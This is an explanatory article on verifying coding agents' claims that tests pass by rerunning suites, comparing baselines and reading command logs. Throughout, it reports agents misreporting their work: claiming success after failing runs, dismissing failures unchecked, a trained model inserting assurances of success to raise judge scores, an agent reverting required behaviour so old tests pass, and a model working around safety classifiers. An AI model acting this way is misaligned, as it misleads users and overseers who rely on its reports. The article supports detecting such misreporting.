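# Verifying Claimed Test Results by Rerunning Test Suites

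## What a claimed test result says and what a rerun can show

Programmers check software with tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare its result with the expected one. AI coding agents now write a large share of new code, and they usually finish a task with a short message to the person who requested it. The message often includes a claim such as "all tests pass". Anyone who doubts the claim can rerun the tests, but the claim can mean several things, and what a rerun proves depends on which one was meant.

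### Tests, runners and outcomes

The documentation of *unittest*, Python's built-in testing framework, defines a test case as a check that particular inputs produce a specific response. One of its examples converts "foo" to capitals and asserts that the result equals "FOO". A test suite is a collection of such tests, and a test runner is the program that finds them, runs them and reports the results. Another common runner for Python is pytest.

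The runner records an outcome for each test it finds. A test passes when it runs to the end and all its assertions hold, and it fails when an assertion does not hold. An error means something else went wrong, such as a crash in the code that prepares the test. The runner skips a test that a programmer has marked as unsuitable for the circumstances, such as a Windows-only test on a Linux machine or one that needs a database nobody has started. An expected failure is a test that a programmer has marked as broken for now; the runner still executes it but does not count its failure against the suite. A test can also be missing from the output because the runner never found it, in which case programmers say the runner did not collect it. In unittest the names of test methods must begin with "test", so renaming `test_split` to `check_split` removes it from the run without any message.

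Test runners classify outcomes differently. unittest counts any exception other than a failed assertion as an error, but in a demonstration run that pytest publishes, pytest reports a test that crashed with a runtime error as a failure. Unexpected passes, where a test marked as broken passes, cause more trouble. unittest counts them as failures, while according to pytest's *How to use skip and xfail*, neither an expected failure nor an unexpected pass makes a pytest suite fail unless the programmer asks for that.

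When a runner finishes, it also returns an exit code, the number any program uses to signal success or failure to whatever started it. Zero means success and every other number means failure. GNU's *Exit Status*, a page in the Bash manual, explains that a program needs one way to succeed and many ways to fail. Bash itself returns 127 when it cannot find a command, so a test run that ends with 127 never started a runner. pytest's *Exit codes* lists seven codes. Code 0 means that all tests passed, 1 that some failed, 2 that the user interrupted the run, 3 that pytest itself broke, 4 that somebody typed the command wrongly, 5 that pytest found no tests, and 6 that the run produced too many warnings.

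A test runner can exit with a non-zero code when no test failed, and with zero when it tested very little. In an example in the unittest documentation, the runner skips all four tests and ends its output with "OK (skipped=4)". An agent that reported "tests OK" after that run would be repeating the runner's result accurately, even though no assertions had run.

### What an agent does and what it hands over

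A coding agent is an AI model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a repository, which contains a project's files and the history of their changes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) presents a benchmark built from the histories of 140 open-source projects. In each task, an agent receives a written specification, the repository and a tool for submitting its work. It edits code, runs tests and submits when it judges that the code meets the specification. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents mostly submit once their own tests pass, even when those tests miss a mistake.

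The user first sees the agent's report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a report as the agent's whole account of its work at one point in a conversation, and a claim as a statement in it that somebody could check. This section concerns claims about test results. The paper also separates whether a report is accurate from whether the code is correct, because an agent can report an unfinished task accurately or good work inaccurately. The two questions need different evidence.

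Agents usually work inside a container, which Docker, a maker of container software, describes as a process on a host machine, isolated from all the other processes there. In practice a container includes its own files and libraries, so two people can run the same code in nearly the same environment. Containers can also separate the agent from the grader. In Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, the agent works in one container and the grader runs in another, which receives only the changes that the agent committed to the repository's history. A background process that the agent left running in its own container therefore cannot affect the grade.

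Checking reports matters most to the people who train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to do more of whatever scored well, including behaviour the trainer never wanted. If the score gives credit for a confident "all tests pass", the model can learn to write that sentence whether or not the tests passed. Yang and colleagues give the example of Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return. It learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, and its scores from an AI judge rose while its accuracy did not. Training produces far more attempts than people can read, so the trainer needs a check that a program can carry out and that persuasive wording cannot affect, such as rerunning the tests.

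### Four statements in one sentence

"All tests pass", at the end of an agent's report, can be taken to make any of these statements, or all of them:

1. The agent ran the tests.
2. That run gave the result the agent reported.
3. The code the agent handed over passes the tests now.
4. The code does what the user asked for.

The first three are about whether the report is accurate, and the last is about whether the code is correct. An invented example shows what a rerun can and cannot establish.

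An online shop asks an agent to make delivery free for orders of 50 euros or more. The repository has 40 tests. The agent edits the pricing code and reports: "Done. All 40 tests pass." A checker then copies the submitted code into a fresh container and runs the suite. The checker can be a program or a person, but it must be separate from the agent. The runner prints 40 passes and returns exit code 0.

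The checker now knows that the code passes, at least in that container. It also has some reason to think the agent's own run ended the same way, since code that passes for one usually passes for the other. But the agent may have seen 39 passes and a failure, corrected a line, and never rerun the suite, in which case its claim would be true of the code but false about the only run it made. Or it may have run nothing and guessed. The checker would see the same 40 passes in either case. The shop may also still have a bug. If the agent wrote "more than 50" where the request was "50 or more", a customer whose basket comes to exactly 50 euros would be charged for delivery, and all 40 tests would still pass because they only cover orders of 20 and 80 euros.

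Suppose instead that the rerun gives 39 passes and one failure. The code now fails a test in the checker's container, but the agent may still have truthfully reported 40 passes. It may have tidied another file between running the suite and handing over the work, or its container may have had a newer version of some library.

This second possibility is common enough that developers complain about it. Holloran (2026), in *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact*, describes a project in which all 3,933 tests passed on the developer's machine, but one failed twice on the server that tests every proposed change. The developer's machine had version 24 of Node, the program that runs the project's JavaScript, and the project required version 26.

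Only a record of what the agent did can settle whether it ran the tests, so rerunning them would not help. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), a set of behavioural tests for AI models, uses no rerun. It compares the agent's final message with its command log and counts the runs in which the agent claims passing tests but the log contains no test command.

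The log also shows what happened in the agent's run, if it contains the output and somebody reads all of it. One of Holloran's agents reported that a suite had passed, but the suite later failed, and the agent admitted when asked that it had looked only at the end of the output. Holloran now requires agents to copy the runner's exact summary line into the report, so that a reader can compare it with the server's log in a few seconds. An agent could still forge the line, but Holloran responds that the false reports in this case came from careless summaries, not deception, and that a summary line is hard to garble.

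Even a complete log may come from a different version of the code than the one in the repository. In one case from *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development examples, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The benchmark also has a sensible rule that when delivered work fails tests the agent never saw, this does not by itself make the agent's report about its own testing false.

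A passing suite is least reliable as evidence that the code does what the user asked for. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents extend a program through successive stages, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages also passed the hidden tests, which check the requested behaviour and which the agent never sees. Across all stages, 50.4% passed the hidden tests, so knowing that the agent's own tests had passed raised the estimated chance of success by only about two percentage points. An established suite written by other people may well be a better guide than the checks an agent chose to run, but it can also fail to test what the user asked for.

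Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, examines an attempted repair to the web framework Django. A user had reported that calling `flush()` on Django's wrapper around its output stream, which should push waiting text out at once, had no effect. Qwen3-Coder, one of the two models that Gao set to work on the repair, left `flush()` as it was and added a flush to every write. As a result, output objects that can write but cannot flush, which had worked before, now crashed. The project's official test writes some text, flushes, writes again, and then checks that the underlying stream was flushed at some point. The writes had already flushed it, so the test passed, and rerunning it would have confirmed the agent's report every time, even though calling `flush()` still did nothing.

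### Three verdicts

After rerunning the tests, a checker judges the claim confirmed, contradicted or undetermined. The claim is confirmed if the tests it refers to ran on exactly the code the agent handed over and the outcomes match it. It is contradicted if the outcomes on that code conflict with it, or if the code itself keeps the tests from running, provided that the checker has ruled out its own set-up as the cause. In every other case it is undetermined. These verdicts concern whether the code passes now, so an agent whose claim is confirmed may not have run any tests, and an agent whose claim is contradicted may have described its own run truthfully.

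A rerun needs a third verdict besides "confirmed" and "contradicted" because the check itself can break down. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives typical examples, such as a suite that times out on an overloaded machine or a check that runs against an outdated copy of the code. The red or green result then carries no information about the agent's work, so Jarmak adds an "indeterminate" status to accepted and rejected, and the remedy is to repeat the check without changing the work. Counting such breakdowns as "contradicted" would punish agents for truthful reports, and counting them as "confirmed" would reward agents for untested code. Jarmak also ties each result to one version of the code, so a pass never carries over to the next version, however small the change. Flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, are another case that one run cannot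 decide.

Gao applies the same rule to individual tests: if the runner breaks before it reaches a test, that test's outcome is unknown, and the checker may not record it as a failure. The agent may still have caused the break. In one of Gao's cases, an agent repairing pytest itself deleted the return value of a neighbouring function that pytest needs in order to start. All four of Gao's prepared checks stopped before any test began. When Gao restored only the return value, the checks ran, and the one for the requested repair failed while the other three passed. If a suite will not start, a checker can run the same tests in the same container on the code as it was before the agent began. If they start normally there, the agent's change caused the problem, and this contradicts "all tests pass" even though no single test has a recorded failure.

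A cautious checker can also overuse the verdict "undetermined". Gao gave language models the records of test runs and asked for a verdict. In one condition, the model Qwen3 read the facts correctly in 40 of 50 answers but gave the right verdict in only 32, because it declined to judge in the other eight of those 40. Some claims cannot be settled, though. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. For 56 of them, the surviving records were not enough to establish what state the work had been in.

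The first step is to estimate how often such claims are false, since that determines how much checking is worthwhile. The checker then identifies the tests the claim refers to, rebuilds the code and its environment, and looks for tests that the agent edited, skipped or weakened. After that, it runs the suite, records the outcomes, and distinguishes false claims from unreliable tests. It can save compute by running fewer tests. Finally, the verdict is used in training or in deciding whether to accept the work.

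## How often such claims are wrong, and in what ways

Published figures on how often agents misreport their tests vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things. The online shop's agent, for example, reported that all 40 tests pass. That report could be false in several ways, and even if it is true, the code could still be wrong.

| What happened | Is the claim false? | What a rerun of all 40 tests shows |
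|---|---|---|
| The agent ran no tests | Yes, if it implied that it had | Nothing unusual, unless the code fails a test |
| The agent ran only some of the tests | Yes, if it meant the whole suite | Any failure among the tests it left out |
| The agent edited the code after its last run | Only if the edit broke a test | A failure, if the edit caused one |
| The run failed and the agent reported success | Yes | The failure, unless the agent fixed it afterwards |
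| The agent read only part of the output | Yes, if the unread part contained a failure | The failure |
| All 40 tests passed and the code is still wrong | No | The same 40 passes |

A rerun exposes a false report only when the submitted code fails a test, so it misses an agent that skipped the tests and correctly guessed that they would pass. The bottom row shows the opposite case, an accurate report about faulty code. This case accounts for most of the large numbers in this field, which people often misquote as rates of false reporting.

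### Agents nearly always run something

Cuadron and Gupta examined what agents had done before submitting their work. For each of five models (Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2), they randomly picked 60 submissions that had failed the hidden tests and 60 that had passed, 300 of each in total. They applied fixed text-matching rules to the agents' commands and output. They counted an agent as having run tests if it called a test runner or ran a Python script of assertions that wrote no file in the repository. They counted it as having claimed success if one of its last three messages said so and the final message contained no hedge.

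| Before submitting, the agent | Rejected (300) | Accepted (300) |
|---|---|---|
| ran tests | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| ran the repository's own suite | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| saw a failure | 76.7% | 62.3% |
| had a last run that passed | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| claimed success | 79.3% | 69.7% |
| had a last run that passed and claimed success | 61.3% | 49.7% |

Rules like these are crude, so Cuadron and Gupta compared them with labels that a language model assigned after reading full transcripts. The two methods agreed on all 100 labels about the agent's actions in 20 submissions, and on the result of the last run in 18 of the 20. After one revision, the rule for success claims agreed with the model in 18 of 20 new cases. An independent re-implementation of the rules gave 56.3% instead of the 61.3% in the last row, so a difference of a few points in this table means little.

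Almost every agent in the sample ran some tests. In a separate count of all 55,487 submissions by ten models, agents called a test runner before 97% of submissions, and no model fell below 90%. Agents therefore seem to rarely invent a test run from nothing here. But the benchmark makes running tests easy, because each container has the project's dependencies installed. An agent on a developer's laptop may face a suite that needs a database or takes an hour, and it probably skips the tests more often.

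Running only part of the suite is more common. Among the rejected submissions, 15% came from agents that never ran the repository's own suite. The true share is probably higher, because running a single existing test file would count as running the suite. Whether the claim is false in such cases depends on what the agent meant by "all tests".

The rules do not cover edits the agent makes after its last test run, because they use the result of the last test command regardless of what the agent did next. *AgentSWE* gives an example of a delivered file that differed from every version the agent had run, which shows that this happens but not how often.

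### Failures that agents saw

In at least 43 of the 300 rejected submissions (14.3%), the agent's own test output named a test that later failed in grading, and the last mention of that test still reported a failure. Cuadron and Gupta treat 43 as a minimum because agents often print only a summary line and the records keep no more than 50 failing tests per submission. A checker that reran the visible tests should have caught these cases, because the agent had run the failing test itself.

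The count does not show that 43 agents lied, because it does not cover what each agent wrote about the failure. Some may have disclosed it or believed that the test had been broken all along.

*FeatureArc* has the best evidence on how agents explain failures away. Ten agents each worked through the same 263 stages. Three language models labelled every transcript, and the majority label was used. A human then labelled 180 stages without seeing the models' labels. The human's labels matched the majority labels on the result of the agent's last test run in 163 of 179 cases.

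The last test run failed in 367 stages, or about 14%. In 321 of those, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its change or existed before it. Such explanations are easy to check by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but agents did this in only 23 of these stages.

An unchecked explanation can still be right. Of the stages that ended with a failing run, 45.2% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, so the agent had often built what the user wanted despite the failure. A plain rerun would reproduce the failure without showing whether the agent caused it. To judge the agent's explanation, the checker also needs a baseline run of the same tests on the code from before the agent began.

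In one of Cuadron and Gupta's cases, GPT-5.6 reported that a project's broader suite passed 152 tests, leaving out two old, unrelated failures in the display of progress bars. A checker that used only the exit code would mark the report false because the run failed. Comparing runs from before and after the change could confirm the report, if only those same two tests failed both times.

About 12% of stages in FeatureArc ended with no test run, a run that found no tests, or output too unclear to classify, so 12% is an upper limit on the share that ended without any test. Cuadron and Gupta found that 3% of submissions had no call to a test runner. FeatureArc's tasks use four programming languages and Cuadron and Gupta's use only Python, which may explain part of the gap.

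### Accurate reports about wrong code

In 184 of 300 rejected submissions (61.3%), the agent's last test run passed and the agent then claimed success. All 184 passing runs were real. The agents reported their results more or less correctly, but the hidden tests found faults that the agents' own tests had not covered.

The 61.3% is also a share of rejected submissions, which Cuadron and Gupta deliberately made half of their sample. In their count of all submissions, only 8.6% failed the hidden tests for the request. Their sample doesn't show how often an ordinary claim of success is wrong.

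In 93 of the 184 cases, the agent had run the repository's own suite and it had passed, so a rerun would most likely have passed too. In the other 91, the agent had relied on its own script or a few selected tests, so rerunning the full suite might have revealed a failure.

Cuadron and Gupta found no sign that running the repository's suite lowers the risk of a fault. They calculated odds ratios, which compare how common a behaviour is among rejected and accepted submissions. A value of 1 means no difference, and a value above 1 means the behaviour is more common among rejected submissions. The odds ratio was 1.44 for running the repository's suite (95% interval 0.90 to 2.29) and 1.33 for a passing last run (0.91 to 1.98). Both intervals include 1. In the larger count, 8.3% of submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests, close to the 8.6% for all submissions.

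FeatureArc's failure rates are much higher, but a passing run made little difference there too. After a passing run, 52.7% of stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, against 45.2% after a failing one. Agents may see more failures on harder stages, so FeatureArc also compared agents that had faced the same stage of the same task, which narrowed the gap to five points (52.9% against 47.9%).

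Passing runs were least reliable right after an undetected mistake. In 713 cases, an agent that had failed the previous stage without being told ended the next one with a passing run, but only 24.5% of those stages passed the hidden tests. The agent based every later test on the faulty code.

The repository's own tests can also be out of date. Cuadron and Gupta traced a case in a small project called lkml, where earlier requests had removed the colon that the program wrote after the word that opens a named block. Claude Fable 5 was then asked only to add a method for writing out lists. When it ran the repository's suite, two old tests failed because they still checked for the colon. Unlike most agents in FeatureArc, it set its changes aside, reran the tests on the code it had received, and confirmed that they had failed before. Then it put the colon back so that everything would pass, and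 reported "All 87 tests pass". That was true, and a rerun would have confirmed it, but the agent had undone behaviour that two earlier requests required, and two hidden tests failed.

An agent that misunderstands a requirement writes the same misunderstanding into its tests, so they can pass when the code is wrong. FeatureArc examined 239 stages in which the agent's checks touched every requirement and passed but the hidden tests failed, with no error left over from an earlier stage. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused 54.4% of these failures, and a missed case or half-finished work caused another 24.3%. In a sample of 60 such stages, the agent could have found the right answer every time. The first expectation that the code failed to meet was explicit in a specification in 34 stages, followed from the specifications in 12, and followed from the code the agent had started with in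 14.

An agent's own tests miss some mistakes. Of the 1,304 stages that failed FeatureArc's hidden tests for new behaviour, 236 failed because the tests did not compile against the agent's code. The agent was at fault in 228 of these, often because it had left out a function that the tests called or given it the wrong type of input. An agent's own tests call functions by the names the agent chose, so they compile.

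Hidden tests are sometimes wrong too, which inflates the share of code counted as wrong. A judge model sorted the 4,787 failed requests in Cuadron and Gupta's main experiment, and a second one then reran 1,733 doubtful cases. The second model attributed 795 failures, about one in six of the 4,787, to a hidden test that was stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. These labels are rough, since two judge models chose the same label only 55% of the time in an earlier exercise of the same kind, but they are a reason not to treat every hidden-test failure as the agent's fault.

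Having a second model read the code cannot replace running tests. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models 2,180 finished implementations each, half of them wrong. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong ones. The other three were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

### What the developers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes how the model was tested before release. It reports that in an automated audit of its behaviour, the model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task, a category that includes far more than false claims about test results. It also describes the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. The model more often followed instructions to state things it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low.

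According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), an account of the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic also documented 886 real sessions of an earlier model's daily use inside the company and six recurring patterns of failure. These included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. An agent that does both can easily report that a test suite passed without having run it. These patterns are useful evidence of the kinds of error to expect, but a collection of failures cannot be used to estimate how often an ordinary report is wrong.

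Days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that applies to any such result. It wrote that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. It advised readers to consider such results alongside the remaining failures, the limits of monitoring and the evidence that models can tell when they are being evaluated. A model that recognises a test may report more carefully than it does in ordinary work.

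### Why the rates differ so much

The measured rate of false reports depends most on whether one counts reports or sessions. *SWE-chat*, a collection of real sessions between open-source developers and coding agents, contained 6,000 sessions with more than 63,000 user prompts, or about ten prompts per session. If an agent reports back after each prompt, 1% of its reports are false, and the errors are independent, then almost 10% of sessions contain a false report.

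Rates can be tiny when measured per response. Anthropic's internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Most responses in a long session just read a file or run a command, and few offer any opportunity for misconduct. A fair rate for test claims would divide by the number of such claims, which someone would first have to find.

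How researchers select their cases matters nearly as much. Yang and colleagues deliberately collected only bad claims, 395 in all, so their collection is a good source for studying what goes wrong but can't be used to estimate how often. The same is true of Cuadron and Gupta's 300 rejected submissions.

How models write also affects the figures. GPT-5.6's last run passed in 95.0% of its rejected submissions, but the rules counted a success claim in only 40.0%. Cuadron and Gupta point out that claim rates depend on whether a model writes a closing message. An agent that submits without one makes no false claims, even if its code is no better.

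The error rate also depends on how hard the work is. After a passing run, 8.3% of submissions failed Cuadron and Gupta's hidden tests, but 47.3% of stages failed FeatureArc's. Even Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent in both benchmarks, failed the tests for new behaviour in 31.6% of FeatureArc's stages, whereas no model failed more than 12.6% of requests in Cuadron and Gupta's count. Each stage in FeatureArc extends the same feature, and errors left over from earlier stages contributed to 72.9% of the failures in later ones. Requests in Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark depend on each other less. These failure rates mostly reflect how hard the tasks are and are little evidence of how honest the agents are.

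None of these studies measures how often a rerun would contradict a claim that all tests pass. That rate will also vary with the agent and the project, so the most reliable way to learn it is to pick claims at random, rerun the full suite for each, and count the contradictions. A few hundred claims are enough for a useful answer. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no false claim among 300 would be about 5%, so finding none would make a rate above 1% unlikely. Finding none among 30 would rule out only rates above roughly 10%.

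## Deciding which tests the claim refers to

A checker that reruns the full suite assumes that the agent's claim referred to the full suite. The online shop's agent wrote "Done. All 40 tests pass." without giving a command, a version of the code or file names. The checker has to choose all three before it can run anything, and those choices can determine whether the claim holds.

### Five fields to fill in

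The missing details may be in the agent's report, the task instructions, the log of the agent's commands, or the project's continuous integration (CI) file, which lists the commands that a server runs to build and test every proposed change.

| Field | Where to look, in order | Default if nothing turns up |
|---|---|---|
| Tests meant | Report, task instructions, CI file | Every test in the repository |
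| Command | Report, task instructions, CI file, agent's last test command | The runner's plain command, from the repository's top folder |
| Code state | Report, if it names a version | The files exactly as the agent handed them over |
| Counts | Report, runner's output in the log | Any number above zero |
| Stated exclusions | The whole report | None |

The default set of tests is broad because the user will add the change to a project whose server runs all its tests. The agent's last command does not define this set. If it did, an agent could run one easy file and correctly report that all tests pass.

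Holloran arrived at the same rule after two agents each reorganised the file that configures a project's CI server and reported passing tests. Renaming a job had broken unit tests that read this file and check its job names. It would have been easy to miss these tests because neither agent had changed the program itself. Holloran's agents now run what the CI file lists and may not decide for themselves which checks are relevant. CI files usually list style checks and builds too, which can fail while every test passes, so a checker of test claims should run only the test commands.

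The checker should also use the project's own test command instead of calling the test functions itself. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), AI models wrote tests for software that agents had built, and the experiment's program called every test function without arguments. Some tests run once for each value in a list, and the test runner normally supplies those values. Without them, these tests crashed on every program, including the reference solution. The mistake affected 282 of the 323 tests that the experiment had counted as invalid.

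By default, a claim about test results refers to the code the recipient gets, even if the agent last ran the tests on a different version. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that pushed a fix and reported the live service as "deployed and healthy". The health check result was real, but it came from an older version, and the new one had not yet started. Gao guards against this mistake by tying each test result to a fingerprint of the source code. A repair counts as complete only if, among other conditions, the latest result for every required check is a pass on the final fingerprint.

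A stated count helps identify the tests. If the shop's suite has 40 tests and the agent reports that "all 6 tests pass", it probably ran one file, and its log should show which. But the count alone should not decide the verdict. If the agent reports 40 passes and the rerun gives 41, the agent may have miscounted, or its machine may have skipped a test, but every test passed in the rerun. The checker can record the wrong number as a separate, smaller error.

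By default, a claim covers every test, because an agent can state an exclusion in half a sentence. Accepting unstated exclusions would reward agents for not stating them.

### Four meanings of "all tests"

In its narrowest meaning, the claim refers only to the tests the agent ran. This is fair to the agent, which can only report what it saw, but it may tell the user very little. Many of the agents that Cuadron and Gupta studied relied on their own script or a few selected tests. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of how coding agents end their work, therefore excludes tests the agent wrote from its search for a successful run. It also notes that a later pass by an outside checker cannot establish what the agent verified at the time, so checking the claim in this sense requires the log as well as a rerun.

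Most users probably understand "all tests" as the suite that the project's own checks run. Some of those tests may have been failing before the agent started, in which case the agent can make "all tests pass" true only by fixing things nobody asked it to fix.

A checker can instead require every test that existed before the change to pass. The agent then cannot shrink the list by deleting or skipping a test, a form of tampering that needs its own checks. The older tests also matter because agents often break them. Cuadron and Gupta gave each agent 20 requests in a row on the same project, each in a fresh conversation. In 38.5% of the first failures in each series, the new request's own tests all passed and only earlier behaviour had broken, so a checker that ran only the new tests would have accepted the work.

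But correct changes can break old tests too. When a user asks for different behaviour, a test of the old behaviour should fail. By the end of the 20 requests, the developers' own later changes had overturned 24.5% of the tests added for earlier requests, and Cuadron and Gupta stopped requiring those tests to pass. Adding tests is sometimes enough to break an old one. In a case from *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write tests that reproduce reported faults, an agent added four good tests to Catch2, a C++ testing framework. Catch2 tests itself partly by comparing its complete output with a saved copy. The new tests changed the totals in that output, so the comparison failed even after the developers' correct repair.

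The last meaning is that the change caused no new failures. The checker tests this by comparing the outcomes with those of a baseline run. This is often what a careful developer wants to know, but it is a weaker claim than "all tests pass" because it can be true while tests that failed before the change still fail.

### Failures that predate the change

The checker can sort the tests by name into a few groups once it has both runs.

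| Before the change | After the change | "All tests pass" | "No new failures" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Passed | Fits | Fits |
| Passed | Failed | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Failed | Failed | Contradicted | Fits |
| Failed | Passed | Fits | Fits |
| Did not exist | Failed | Contradicted | Contradicted |

The third row causes most disputes. If an agent writes "all tests pass" without mentioning a failure that existed before its change, the claim is false, and the user will find out when the CI server rejects the change. The verdict should be "contradicted", with a note that the agent did not cause the failure. If the agent does mention the old failure, the checker should exclude it from the claim and use the baseline to confirm that the test was already failing.

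Agents seldom do this test themselves. *FeatureArc* sorts their explanations for remaining failures into those that a baseline run supports, those that nobody verified, and those that the agent's own record contradicts. Most of its authors work at Tencent, and the Tencent model in the study, Hunyuan 4 Preview, explained away the final failure in 44 of 46 stages but checked the starting code in only five of the 44. A baseline run leaves no explanation unverified, whatever the agent did, but it requires running the suite twice.

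A test that fails both before and after the agent's change can still hide new damage. Suppose one of the shop's tests had always failed because a price lacked its euro sign, and the change now makes the pricing code crash. Someone comparing only the outcomes would mistake the crash for the old failure, but comparing the error messages as well would reveal it.

### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass lists

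Benchmark builders can be more exact because they have a correct solution to compare with. *StatePortal* (2026), a paper on testing interactive software, gives the usual definitions. A fail-to-pass test fails on the code before the correct repair and passes after it, so it checks what the repair was supposed to change. A pass-to-pass test passes on both versions and checks what the repair should leave alone. In the shop, a test that expects free delivery at exactly 50 euros would be fail-to-pass, and a test that expects a charge at 20 euros would be pass-to-pass. Assigning these labels requires running the suite on both versions, because reading a test doesn't show how each version behaves.

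Cuadron and Gupta add the developers' new tests to the old code and run the suite three times, then add the developers' change and run it three more times. They repeat the runs to keep flaky tests off the lists of tests that an agent's work must pass. The work passes only if the runner records every listed test as "passed", so a skipped, crashed, renamed or missing test counts as a failure. This rule is reasonable here because the developers' code has already passed every listed test in the same environment. It would be harsh for an arbitrary suite, where some tests skip themselves for good reasons.

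An exit code is not enough to build the lists. *SWE-Factory* (2025), a system that builds such benchmarks automatically, compares exit codes before and after the correct repair. In one case from the Python library attrs, an import error stopped pytest while it was collecting tests, so none ran until after the repair, when all 21 passed. The exit code changed from failure to success, but none of the 21 tests had been seen to fail, and some may have covered behaviour that was never broken. To keep such cases out, Cuadron and Gupta separate runner errors from test failures and retry them.

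Even carefully built lists leave things out:

- Tests that fail both before and after the correct repair appear on neither list.
- The agent's own new tests are missing, since the builders made the lists without them.
- Behaviour that no test covers is missing too. *StatePortal* deliberately collects repairs for which the project's suite passes on both the repaired code and the code with the repair reversed. "All tests pass" is true of both versions, so it cannot show whether the fault is still there.
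- Some benchmarks keep the pass-to-pass list short to save time, and so miss faults elsewhere in the project.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, measured the effect of running only a short list of tests. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of repairs to Python projects, ran only the test files that the developers had edited for the repair. They took three tools' repairs that had passed this check and ran every test file in the repository. On average, 7.8% of these repairs failed, which lowered the tools' success rates by 4.5 percentage points.

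Ordinary projects have no correct solution to compare with, so a checker can only approximate one of the lists, by requiring every test that passed in the baseline run to pass again. This doesn't identify the tests whose results the request was meant to change. Because the agent never saw the hidden tests, failing a listed test is evidence that the code is wrong rather than that the agent's report is false.

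### Empty runs, filtered runs and cautious reports

A run that collects no tests should never confirm a claim. *FeatureArc* gives such runs their own label, separate from passes and failures. The checker can try the same command on the baseline. If it finds tests there, the agent's change caused the empty run, which contradicts the claim that "all tests pass". If it finds none, the command may be wrong or the project may have no tests, and the verdict is undetermined until the checker knows which.

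Test runners also let a programmer run only tests chosen by name, and pytest calls the rest deselected. A filtered run can end with a line such as "38 passed, 2 deselected". If the report mentions that the agent left out two tests, the claim covers the other 38. If it says only that all tests pass, the claim covers all 40, and the checker runs the two that the agent left out.

Partial claims should also be read literally. "The pricing tests pass; I did not run the database tests" is not false if the database tests fail. Such a failure may mean that the agent did less than the user asked, but the report is still accurate. "The tests should pass" is a prediction. The checker can still run the suite to learn whether the code passes, but it should not record that the agent claimed to have run anything. Similarly, *Knowing When to Stop* does not count a missing final statement, or one that the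 agent marked as unverified, as a claim of success.

A caveat qualifies only the part of a claim it covers. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that rebuilt a plugin, tested its start-up in isolation against an imitation of the host program, and told the user that it "should start normally" and would not hang. When the user tried the plugin, it hung. The word "should" expressed some doubt, but the agent promised far more than a 19-millisecond test against an imitation could show.

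Cautious reports need checking too, since an agent can avoid every false claim by claiming nothing. Yang and colleagues suggest comparing three reports on identical work, one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges everything. All three should get the same credit for the work, but a good measure of reporting should score them differently. In one of their examples, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places but had missed one. The accurate correction keeps the places it did change and flags the missing one. Withdrawing the whole claim would also remove the error, but the user would lose true information. A checker should therefore split a sentence into parts and judge each part separately.

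### Two cases with several verdicts

In both cases, the agent's tests passed, as it reported, but its work failed the benchmark's hidden tests. Cuadron and Gupta chose these cases for clarity, not at random, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

The first comes from cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. GPT-5.6 was asked to add three decorators, which are labels that a programmer writes above a function to give it extra behaviour. Two of them, for arguments and options, also had to register a command when used alone, and GPT-5.6 built this correctly. The next request, in a fresh conversation, was to make all three work together on one function, with the command decorator completing the registration. It did not mention using one alone. GPT-5.6 saw that the decorators had been added in the latest commit and concluded that there was no earlier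 behaviour to preserve. It changed the argument and option decorators so that they only stored information for the command decorator, and using either one alone no longer registered a command.

This agent had reported 152 passes apart from two old progress-bar failures, and said that all 41 application tests passed. The new hidden test passed, but of the 197 tests that had passed on the code the agent received, two from the previous request now failed. Neither was in the repository, because the benchmark hides its tests from the agent.

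In the second case, the lkml project, Claude Fable 5 put back a colon that earlier requests had removed, so that two out-of-date tests would pass. It then reported "All 87 tests pass". Both hidden tests for the new request passed, but two of 89 previously passing tests failed.

| Meaning of the claim | cleo | lkml |
|---|---|---|
| The tests the agent ran | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| The project's suite, with stated exclusions | Confirmed if the same two tests fail in the baseline run | Confirmed |
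| Every test already in the repository, no exclusions | Contradicted by the two old failures | Confirmed |
| No new failures among visible tests | Confirmed if the same two tests fail in the baseline run | Confirmed |
| Hidden fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass lists | Code fails 2 of 197 older tests | Code fails 2 of 89 older tests |

The cleo column assumes that the project's checks run the whole suite. A checker that ignored the stated exclusions would judge GPT-5.6 as harshly as an agent that concealed the two failures, so agents would have no reason to disclose failures.

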